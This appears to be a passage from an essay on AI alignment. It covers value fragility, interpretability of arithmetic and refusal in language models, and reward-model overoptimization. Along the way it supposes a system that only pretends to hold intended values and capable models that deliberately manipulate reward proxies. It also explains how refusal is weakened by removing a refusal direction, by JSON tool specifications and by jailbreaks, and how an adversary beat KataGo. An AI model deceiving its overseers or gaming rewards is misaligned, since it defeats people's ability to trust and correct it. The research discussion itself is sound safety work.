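Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that Yudkowsky's examples set an entire component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. Human faces would be "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But systems that learn faces from data almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person listing human values might forget boredom. Grace argues that people formed their view of the problem when the plan seemed closer to writing values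 down, and didn't revise it when learning from examples turned out to work so well.

A toy model from another essay helps show what they disagree about. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), part of the *Better Futures* series from the research group Forethought, suggests that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In one example, six factors average 0.78, but their product is 0.021 because one of them is only 0.03. For five factors drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected product is about 0.03.

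This resembles the chain model, but with degrees of success instead of right and wrong steps. Under it, Yudkowsky and Grace can both be right about their own cases. If ten factors are each 5% below the ideal, the product is still about 60% of the maximum, but if any one factor is zero, the product is zero. The random draws in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example are a poor guide to a trained system, since training is supposed to keep factors away from zero. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether training leaves small errors in many factors or leaves some factor at zero.

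On that question, Grace has a good case against simple omissions. Language models are trained on a lot of text about boredom, so it would be odd if they had no concept of it. But the comparison with faces has two limits. Grace accepts the first: a system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything, and we could not infer them from the accuracy of its moral verdicts.

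The other limit concerns the training data. People are very good at telling whether a picture shows a normal face, so they can supply reliable examples and spot a bad result. They are much worse at recognising good societies. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived among practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, often without seeing them as wrong, even when they were the victims. A model trained on such a society's verdicts could pool thousands of cues and still be wrong, because the cues would all be biased in the same direction. More data of the same kind would increase the model's confidence without correcting the bias.

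### Searching for the highest score

Some critics of the comparison with faces object that a face generator is meant to produce typical faces, whereas an AI system with goals may search for the plan that its learned values rate most highly. A plan can get the top rating because it is excellent or because the rating is wrong, and a wide search makes a wrong rating more likely to be the reason.

Suppose a learned judge makes a serious mistake about one plan in 100,000, and rates that plan above every sound one. A plan drawn at random is almost certain to be sound. But a planner that compares N independent plans and takes the one with the top score chooses a sound plan only if the judge has made no such mistake about any of them, which has a probability of 0.99999 to the power N. That probability is 99% with 1,000 plans, 37% with 100,000, and less than 0.01% with a million.

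This is the chain formula again, with a half-length of about 69,000 plans. A search can therefore make a fuzzy judgment fragile in the same way as an exact computation. Each verdict may pool many cues and be very reliable, but the search fails if even one of many verdicts is wrong in the dangerous direction. The same applies when a person keeps rewording a harmful request until a model accepts it.

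Training can exert a similar pressure. Developers often use a *reward model*, a network trained on human or AI preferences, to score another model's outputs, and then adjust that other model to get higher scores. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the adjustments will tend to make the other model produce it more often. Errors that are rare among ordinary answers can then become common.

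The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold. The judge may not overrate any plan enough for it to outscore the best sound plans, or may overrate only plans that the system would never consider. The planner may also search less aggressively. If it picked at random from the top-scoring tenth of a very large set of plans, it would choose a misjudged one about once in 10,000 times, and comparing more plans would not raise that rate. An agent also need not seek whatever would most strongly trigger its own sense of value, just as people who want good friends don't usually look for the person most skilled at seeming friendly.

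In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith examines the general version of this argument, known as extremal Goodhart. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. In the extremal version, two sets of values agree well enough over a limited range of options but diverge over the far larger range that a powerful optimiser searches, so the best outcome by one set is no better than a random outcome by the other. Carlsmith considers this the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility, but not airtight, because it needs a fuller account of when and why the values diverge.

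Carlsmith also notes that nothing in the argument is specific to AI. People's values differ too, and one person's values change over time. If any small difference were disastrous under strong optimisation, almost everyone would have to regard a future designed by almost anyone else as worthless. Carlsmith instead thinks that many people would create futures far better than worthless. This is a good reason to doubt the most sweeping version of the fragility claim, but it is less reassuring about AI systems, whose values might differ from ours more than people's values differ from each other's.

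The human comparison does show how differences can stay hidden in familiar cases. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track before branching off to opposite sides of a city. Stealing from the poor is wrong under all the theories, so a test made up of such cases could not distinguish them. In extreme cases, they lead to very different conclusions. Each theory's principle stays the same throughout, so none of them has broken down when they diverge. A trained value could go wrong in this way without any loss of competence, and the change might look as sudden from outside as a capability cliff.

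Fragility is easier to discuss as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome becomes when the values change by a given amount. Sensitivity depends on what counts as a small change, since a difference that seems slight to people may be large in a network's internal representation, or the reverse. It also depends on how much control the system has and whether people can correct it. Slightly wrong values may do little lasting harm in one assistant among many that its developers can retrain, but nobody can correct a system that has taken permanent control of everything.

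Fragility in this sense describes how much harm an error in values does, whereas a capability cliff describes how quickly errors appear as a task grows. Someone could therefore believe that value is extremely fragile and that moral judgment degrades gradually, or the reverse. The two are connected in the calculation about search, where a fixed and very small error rate becomes disastrous as the number of options grows.

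### Value judgments that do need chained steps

Most everyday moral judgments seem to need few steps. We don't need a long calculation to see what is wrong with emptying a stranger's bank account. But some value judgments depend on exact reasoning, and the reply's distinction between moral judgment and arithmetic doesn't apply to those.

Tracing remote consequences is one example. Suppose an assistant advises a town on whether to allow a new pesticide. It has to estimate how much will wash into the river, what that will do to the fish, who eats the fish, and what farmers will use if the town says no. If there are ten links and the assistant gets each right 95% of the time, it gets the whole chain right about 60% of the time. It may therefore recommend a policy that poisons families even if it easily recognises that poisoning them is bad.

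A test that scores only final verdicts could miss much of this weakness. The question of whether to allow the pesticide has two possible answers, so an assistant that makes a mistake in its reasoning may still give the right one by luck. If it has an even chance of being right after a mistake, its recommendations will be right about 80% of the time although its reasoning is right only 60% of the time. For the same reason, accuracy on longer chains would level off near 50% instead of dropping to zero.

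Layered rules can also require exactness. Suppose a hospital's rules say that staff must keep a patient's records private unless the patient consents, that consent doesn't count if the patient couldn't understand the request, and that a legal guardian may then consent instead. Missing one layer can reverse the answer. Other cues may not help, because a polite, urgent message from a real doctor looks much the same whether or not the consent is valid. This kind of case is closer to Zhang and colleagues' logic problems than to face recognition. On those problems, models fell to the level of guessing as the number of operators and inferences grew.

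Sometimes the exact part is arithmetic. A one-in-a-million risk of death for 30 million people amounts to 30 expected deaths, ten times as many as an accident that is certain to kill three. A judge that relied on how vivid each harm seemed could easily misjudge which is worse. Many people would dispute that expected deaths alone determine which is worse, but anyone who gives them weight has to multiply correctly.

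In all these cases, the model could have the right values and still fail because it lacked skill. Training it to care more about patients would not help it notice that a consent form was invalid. Remedies that move capability cliffs, such as more reasoning and tool use, seem more promising, as do checks on the intermediate steps. The analogy between capability cliffs and failures of value judgment works best here, because a cliff in the reasoning would directly produce a cliff in the verdict.

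Developers can sometimes avoid the chain by giving a model a simpler rule. An assistant that refuses all help with making poisons only has to recognise the kind of request, not forecast what a particular customer will do with the poison. That task is much closer to fuzzy classification. However, the assistant will also turn away some chemists with good reasons for asking.

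## What interpretability shows about heuristics and values

People who argue from capability cliffs assume that training builds skills and values out of the same kind of shortcut heuristics, while their critics assume that a model combines many cues when it makes a value judgment. Interpretability researchers can partly check these assumptions by tracing which parts of a network produce its answers, as they have done for short sums and for refusals.

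### Arithmetic from a pool of rough rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by following an algorithm or by remembering answers. They found something in between, which they call a bag of heuristics. They studied Llama3-8B most closely and got similar results from three other models. All four models are now old.

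To find which components affect the answer, the researchers ran a model on one arithmetic problem, replaced a single component's activity with its activity on another problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where neurons (single units that fire more or less strongly) in the middle and later layers produce the answer. Many of these neurons raise the scores of particular answers when they fire. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the problems right.

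Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, having certain digits or leaving a certain remainder. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose two more neurons of the kinds that Nikankin and colleagues describe also fire, one boosting numbers that end in 8 and the other boosting numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves the right remainder. So 158 gets three boosts, no other number gets more than two, and the model reaches the right answer without borrowing from the tens column.

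The real pool is much larger, which gives it some redundancy. When the researchers switched off every neuron of one heuristic type, accuracy on the sums that fitted that type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still got many of these sums right because of its other heuristics. The researchers also compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost, so the correct answer seems to have lost narrowly to another.

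However, the study doesn't show that a bag of heuristics causes capability cliffs. Its sums used numbers up to 300, which these models encode as single tokens, so it never tested longer numbers. A pool of neurons tuned to familiar ranges would presumably help little far outside them, and many of the cues it relies on would disappear at once. This could plausibly explain a cliff, but confirming it would require tracing the same neurons through the collapse.

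### Small networks that learn the rule

Some small networks learn a true algorithm. The standard example is modular addition, which works like a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, a method that works for every pair of numbers. On the clock, 8 is 240 degrees and 6 is 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is two o'clock.

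On a dial with 100 positions, neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse, so the network uses several dials that turn at different speeds. On a dial that moves 37 places per step, neighbours are 133 degrees apart. *Assign and Add* (2026) gives the form researchers expect a neuron's input to take for numbers n and m on a dial with N positions: cos(2πkn/N + α) + cos(2πkm/N + β), where k sets the speed and α and β shift the starting points.

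*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that networks that seem to solve modular addition differently all use one abstract method, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each remainder is the same sort of clue as the remainder rule in the subtraction above. The small network's solution counts as an algorithm because its clues cover every possible answer and together identify the right one.

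Modular addition is a limited counterexample, because its numbers have a fixed range, so a network can't be tested on sums longer than those in training, and it requires no carrying between columns. But *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication learned an explicit carry when a space came before each digit of the answer, which gave the network a place to store it. The paper suggests that large models rely on heuristics because their training data didn't require them to learn a systematic carry. If that's right, networks learn heuristics when training requires nothing more, and refusal training that consists almost entirely of chats may likewise teach only heuristics.

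### Larger models fall somewhere in between

A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other computes from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of ones-digit and tens-digit features in Llama 3.1 8B.

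These rough rules can be surprisingly general. Claude's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also fires in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The year of publication is 36 plus 1959, the year before the founding. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two 9s changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the feature to add.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Even for month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the copied activity produced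 the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the addition had worked but the conversion to a month had failed. An agent that recognises harm and complies anyway may be failing at a similar late step.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied arithmetic problems that Llama-3 models solved in one format, such as Python code, but got wrong in another. The models used the same core neurons for all the formats. Copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons fire, not from separate machinery for each format. That seems right, but these neurons produce the answer, so copying their activity probably copies the answer too, and doesn't show why they fired wrongly.

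These findings may not extend to newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested how much circular features like the dials control a model's answer. Changing only those features had 84% of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B, but 23% in the newer Gemma4-12B. Gemma must represent numbers in a more distributed way, which researchers understand less well.

The philosophy paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) sensibly argues from the Llama result that finding a general circuit gives reason to trust the model on unseen cases, to the extent that the model keeps using that circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output. The same two conditions would apply to a circuit for recognising harm.

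### A direction for refusal

Researchers look for the mechanism behind refusal by comparing a model's internal states. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average the states for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first to get the *refusal direction*.

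In a two-dimensional example, if harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, −1), the difference is (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A new request with state (3, 2) then has a refusal score of 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.6. The harmful average scores 5.2 and the harmless average 0.2, so the new request's score is closer to the harmful average's.

This score, called a projection, measures how far the state lies along one line, not the probability of refusal or how much harm a request would do. Researchers also need to intervene on the direction to show that it matters. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives the reason in discussing a related method, which is that reading a variable from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across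 languages, Arditi and colleagues intervened on the refusal direction in 2024 and showed that removing it suppresses refusal of harmful requests, while adding it makes models refuse harmless ones.

### Why tool descriptions weaken refusal

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, used refusal scores to find which part of an agent's context weakens its refusals. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each of 400 harmful requests as a harmless one with as few changes as possible. They extracted the refusal direction from 70% of the pairs, presented as ordinary chats, and tested it on the rest. Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat but only 3% as an agent.

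The researchers then added the parts of the agent's context one at a time. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Input | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
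| Tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Original format with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The specifications list the model's tools and how to call them, usually in JSON, a structured data format. They caused the largest drop in every model. Rewriting the same information as plain text mostly reversed the drop, but keeping the JSON and replacing its meaningful words with invented ones did not. Padding the chats to the same length caused a much smaller drop. So the format caused most of the drop, even though it is irrelevant to whether a request is acceptable.

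Pan and colleagues also measured how the JSON format changed Llama's internal state on average, and subtracted that change while the model was answering. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. A stronger correction mostly produced garbled output. This is good evidence that the change in state helps cause the unsafe behaviour, though the method is crude.

This is the closest match so far to a shortcut heuristic in a trained value, because an irrelevant feature, the format, changes the outcome while the harm stays the same. But the model need not have a wrong rule about harm. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate JSON specifications with taking action. If so, the format strongly pushes the model to act, and this competes with an otherwise sound judgment.

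When the researchers extracted a new refusal direction from the agent prompts, Llama's score rose from 0.740 to 0.834. The format had therefore partly moved the distinction between harmful and harmless requests to a different direction and partly blurred it.

The effect of format varies a lot between models. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard in which the model first judges a request using plain-text tool descriptions, and compared it with a JSON version. On a separate set of harmful requests, plain text raised Llama's refusal rate from 6% to 72%. It lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 66% to 57%, though that model handled more requests correctly overall. A weakness this severe in Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model, may be mild or absent in a stronger one.

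### Persona features

Refusal is only one trained value, and a narrow one. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, links it to internal features that represent types of character, and reports that a "toxic persona" feature was especially influential. Strengthening this feature made a model behave worse, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Monitoring the feature sometimes also revealed that training was producing a misaligned model before tests of the model's answers did.

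*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found similar features in four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

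The features could in principle be by-products of the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts against this, because it identified the relevant part of the model's internal space before any misaligned model had been trained. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility: harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. It proposes repeating the harmful training while preserving how the model answers as each character. If the assistant still turned harmful, the loss of those distinctions could not be the whole explanation.

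Persona features could cause sudden, widespread failure in a way that has little to do with arithmetic. If many good behaviours depend on the model staying in one character, a change of character could alter them all at once without making the model less competent. Such a failure would be more like pursuing a different goal than getting an answer wrong.

### A shallow switch or a rich concept

The refusal direction seems at first to support the argument from cliffs. If changing one direction can turn refusal off, the trained value may be little more than a refusal behavior tied to the chat format, with no deeper representation of harm behind it.

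But a refusal is close to a yes-or-no decision, so even a judgment that draws on a lot of information has to be reduced to something simple before the model acts. Finding a single direction at the end therefore tells us little about how much information went into the judgment. The study in Transformer Circuits Thread found many features for specific dangers feeding into more general features for harmful requests, which then lead to refusal. It suggests that Claude learned the specific dangers from its original training text, and that later training connected them to refusal. For example, Claude refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either product alone. A detector that reacted to single alarming words would struggle to make that distinction.

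Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found a cone of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, which suggests a shared core with variations for each kind of refusal.

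An experiment could separate the two readings by changing a request's format while recording both the specific harm features and the refusal direction. If the harm features stayed active and only the refusal signal faded, the concept would be intact but weakly connected to action. If the harm features faded too, the model would be losing the concept itself. It would also help to remove cues from a request one at a time, because a rich concept should survive the loss of any one of them.

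The existing evidence favours the view that models have a rich concept of harm, but that its connection to their actions is easily disrupted. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that harm remained readable in agents is consistent with this. Together, these findings suggest that the reply is largely right about how models judge harm, and that the argument from cliffs is stronger when applied to whether they act on that judgment.

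### Where the two pictures overlap

A model that uses a bag of heuristics is combining many cues. Each neuron that promotes 158 supplies weak evidence for it, and the model's answer depends on the total, much as in the voting model. So the reply can't rest on a contrast between arithmetic, as these models do it, and judgments that combine many partial signals. The argument from cliffs also can't rest on the assumption that relying on heuristics is a sign of brittleness, because models still got many sums right when a whole type of heuristic was switched off.

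Arithmetic can even involve a gradual judgment with a threshold. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, when adding three ten-digit numbers, represents the pressure to carry as a continuous value and then in effect rounds it down. If the next column to the right adds up to 14 and the one after it to 11, the pressure is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. If the next three columns each add up to 9, the pressure is 0.999 and the carry is 0, but a slight overestimate would make the carry 1. The model's errors clustered near such boundaries and were usually off by one.

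An error of 0.002 in an internal estimate can make a long sum wrong. An equally small error can turn a refusal into compliance if the refusal score is close to the threshold, but the score for a flagrantly harmful request should start much further away. A long sum has no comparable protection, because it contains many carries and some of them are likely to fall near a boundary.

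## How learned classifiers behave outside their training data

A flagrantly harmful request is safely far from a model's refusal threshold only if the model's judgment of harm stays reliable in situations unlike its training. The reply to the argument from cliffs assumes that it will, because fuzzy classification supposedly degrades gradually. Researchers have tested this assumption on classifiers of photographs, written answers and positions in the board game Go. The results differ greatly, and much of the difference depends on whether anyone was searching for the classifier's mistakes.

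### Image classifiers under ordinary shift

Recognising what is in a photograph is the standard example of fuzzy classification. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the ImageNet-C benchmark adds simple corruptions to them, such as blur and noise, at graded strengths. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) credits ImageNet-C with showing that one classifier can be less accurate than another overall yet lose accuracy more gradually as the corruption grows. So even among classifiers doing the same fuzzy task, some decline gradually and others suddenly.

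Dünkel and colleagues wanted more realistic shifts, so they used an image generator to gradually add snow or an artistic style to the same picture. They tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 such shifts at five strengths. The ranking of the classifiers changed with the type and strength of the shift, so the best classifier in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow.

They also define a *failure point* for each picture, the smallest shift at which the classifier gets it wrong. As with refusals near a threshold, average accuracy can decline smoothly even though the classifier's answer for each picture goes from right to wrong in one step.

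*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on variants of standard image collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on data like their training data were also more accurate on data that differed from it. When both accuracies were plotted on a suitably stretched scale, the models fell close to a straight line. This held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training, although the relation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for a collection of tissue images.

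This is encouraging, but the line only compares different models on one shift. It doesn't show that any one model's accuracy declines gradually as the shift grows, since all the models could lose 30 points and still fall on a line. It does suggest that good test scores rarely come from shortcuts that backfire elsewhere, because a model that relied on such shortcuts would do well on data like its training data but badly on shifted data.

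### When good test scores mislead

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute that suggestion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most of the popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would expose harmful shortcuts. These shortcuts use spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies the right answer in training but needn't do so elsewhere.

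Suppose 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 95% of the orcas are in water. A classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of the pictures right. It will do equally well on pictures from another country where the cows also stand on grass, so testing it there won't reveal that it relies on the background. If the new pictures show 95% of the cows on beaches and 95% of the orcas on dry land, its accuracy falls to 5%. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that a shift which reliably exposes such a shortcut shouldn't produce a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original kind of data and accuracy on the shifted data. A strong positive correlation is therefore a sign that the benchmark didn't include such a shift.

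Their argument leaves open how common these shifts are. A benchmark made of photographs from new places may lack them because new places seldom reverse the correlations a model has learned. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, offer evidence that existing benchmarks do contain such shifts but that averaging hides them. They found subsets of the shifted data, sometimes more than half of it, on which models that scored higher on data from the training distribution did worse.

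*Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, describes how Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and ran them on data from another. Salaudeen then looked for examples that the models that performed best in the first setting tended to get wrong. For chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

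A search through enough examples will always turn up some that good models happen to get wrong, so it isn't surprising that such a subset exists. The result is more convincing because the subsets have recognisable content, like the pleural patients, and because the researchers separated out examples that were simply hard. But "more than half" describes the worst subset that a deliberate search could find. Someone who picked a new hospital at random would usually see the reassuring average.

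Training can also break the relation between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when models fitted wrong training labels, higher accuracy on unshifted images went with lower accuracy on shifted satellite images. The usual relation held when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong ones. Trained values may be vulnerable to this too, because the people who rate a model's answers disagree and make mistakes.

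Some methods use a model's behaviour on new data to predict its accuracy there, without needing the right answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested these methods and found that they failed on shifts involving strong spurious correlations, where developers most need a warning. The predictions tracked the real accuracy ranking fairly well when the shifted groups were different categories of object, without strong spurious correlations.

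For refusals, the chat format may be the grassy background, and tests on more chats would not expose it.

### Adversarial examples

Unlike the data in the failures described so far, an *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Image classifiers that match or surpass people on ordinary pictures are still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

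This is compatible with the evidence that classifiers tolerate noise, as a simple sum shows. Suppose a classifier adds up contributions from 10,000 pixels and answers "cat" if the total is above zero, and a certain picture scores 1,000. Random noise raises or lowers each contribution by 1. Most of these changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 100, the square root of 10,000. To change the answer, the noise would have to move the total ten times that far, which practically never happens.

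An attacker who knows how the classifier works can lower every contribution at once. Lowering each by 0.2 takes 2,000 off the total, so the classifier no longer recognizes the cat, although each pixel changed by only a fifth as much as under the harmless noise. As in the vote among cues, pooling doesn't help when the errors are all in the same direction. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but the example shows that average robustness and worst-case robustness are different properties, and a test with random noise, however large, measures only average robustness.

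Developers can somewhat improve an image classifier's worst-case robustness by training it on pictures altered to fool it. This training takes a lot of computing and may reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Reward models

A reward model is the closest thing in current practice to a trained classifier of value. As a language model trains to get high scores from it, the language model's answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Researchers can measure this distribution shift.

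Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a learned reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

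They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so as to earn higher proxy scores. For both, the researchers measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Their distance d is the square root of the divergence, and the true reward R, starting from zero, follows these formulas:

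- for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains erode. Both must be fitted to the data separately for each method. The formula for reinforcement learning probably doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

In the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value of zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. The next table applies the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from the experiments.

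| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

In this example, the reward would return to zero only when the proxy was used to choose among about 24 million answers, so this overoptimization is very different from a capability cliff.

The decline was also predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. β fell smoothly as reward models got larger, so the researchers could predict the peak reward for a reward model of a given size. A larger language model did not overoptimise more, although they tested only two sizes.

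The formulas also help explain the decline. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus independent random noise of equal variance. As the proxy score rises, the true score then rises about half as much, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed decline mainly to errors that appear outside the proxy's training range. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Rewarding length is a shortcut heuristic about value, and in these experiments relying on such a heuristic did gradual damage.

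Later results are broadly consistent with this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of true reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, which suggests that the smooth rise and fall is better supported than the exact formula.

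Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data affects the peak in true reward. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They conclude that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Past a certain point, optimising harder doesn't help without more data, and the gain from more data is slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

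The predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward with clean labels, and around 95% with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the evidence for slow, smooth improvement is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

This is the best evidence for the reply, because these learned judgments of value degrade gradually as the shift grows. But a gradual decline can still be serious. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the true reward eventually falls below its starting value and keeps falling without limit, while the proxy's score keeps rising. A developer who watched only the proxy's score would see steady improvement.

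The experiments also don't cover every way a judge can fail. The gold models are networks too, so the experiments can't detect errors that the gold models and proxies share, or any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues note that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that more capable models might, possibly with abrupt changes that break the trend. They also mention a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that found sudden transitions in some other reinforcement learning environments. Smooth overoptimization is therefore well supported in one kind of setting, but I would not expect it to hold everywhere.

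### KataGo's blind spot

A much more abrupt failure occurs in the game of Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, learned the game by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from the current position. A tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

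In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit but had no access to its weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game early, which the researchers blocked with a simple rule. They then trained a second version with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

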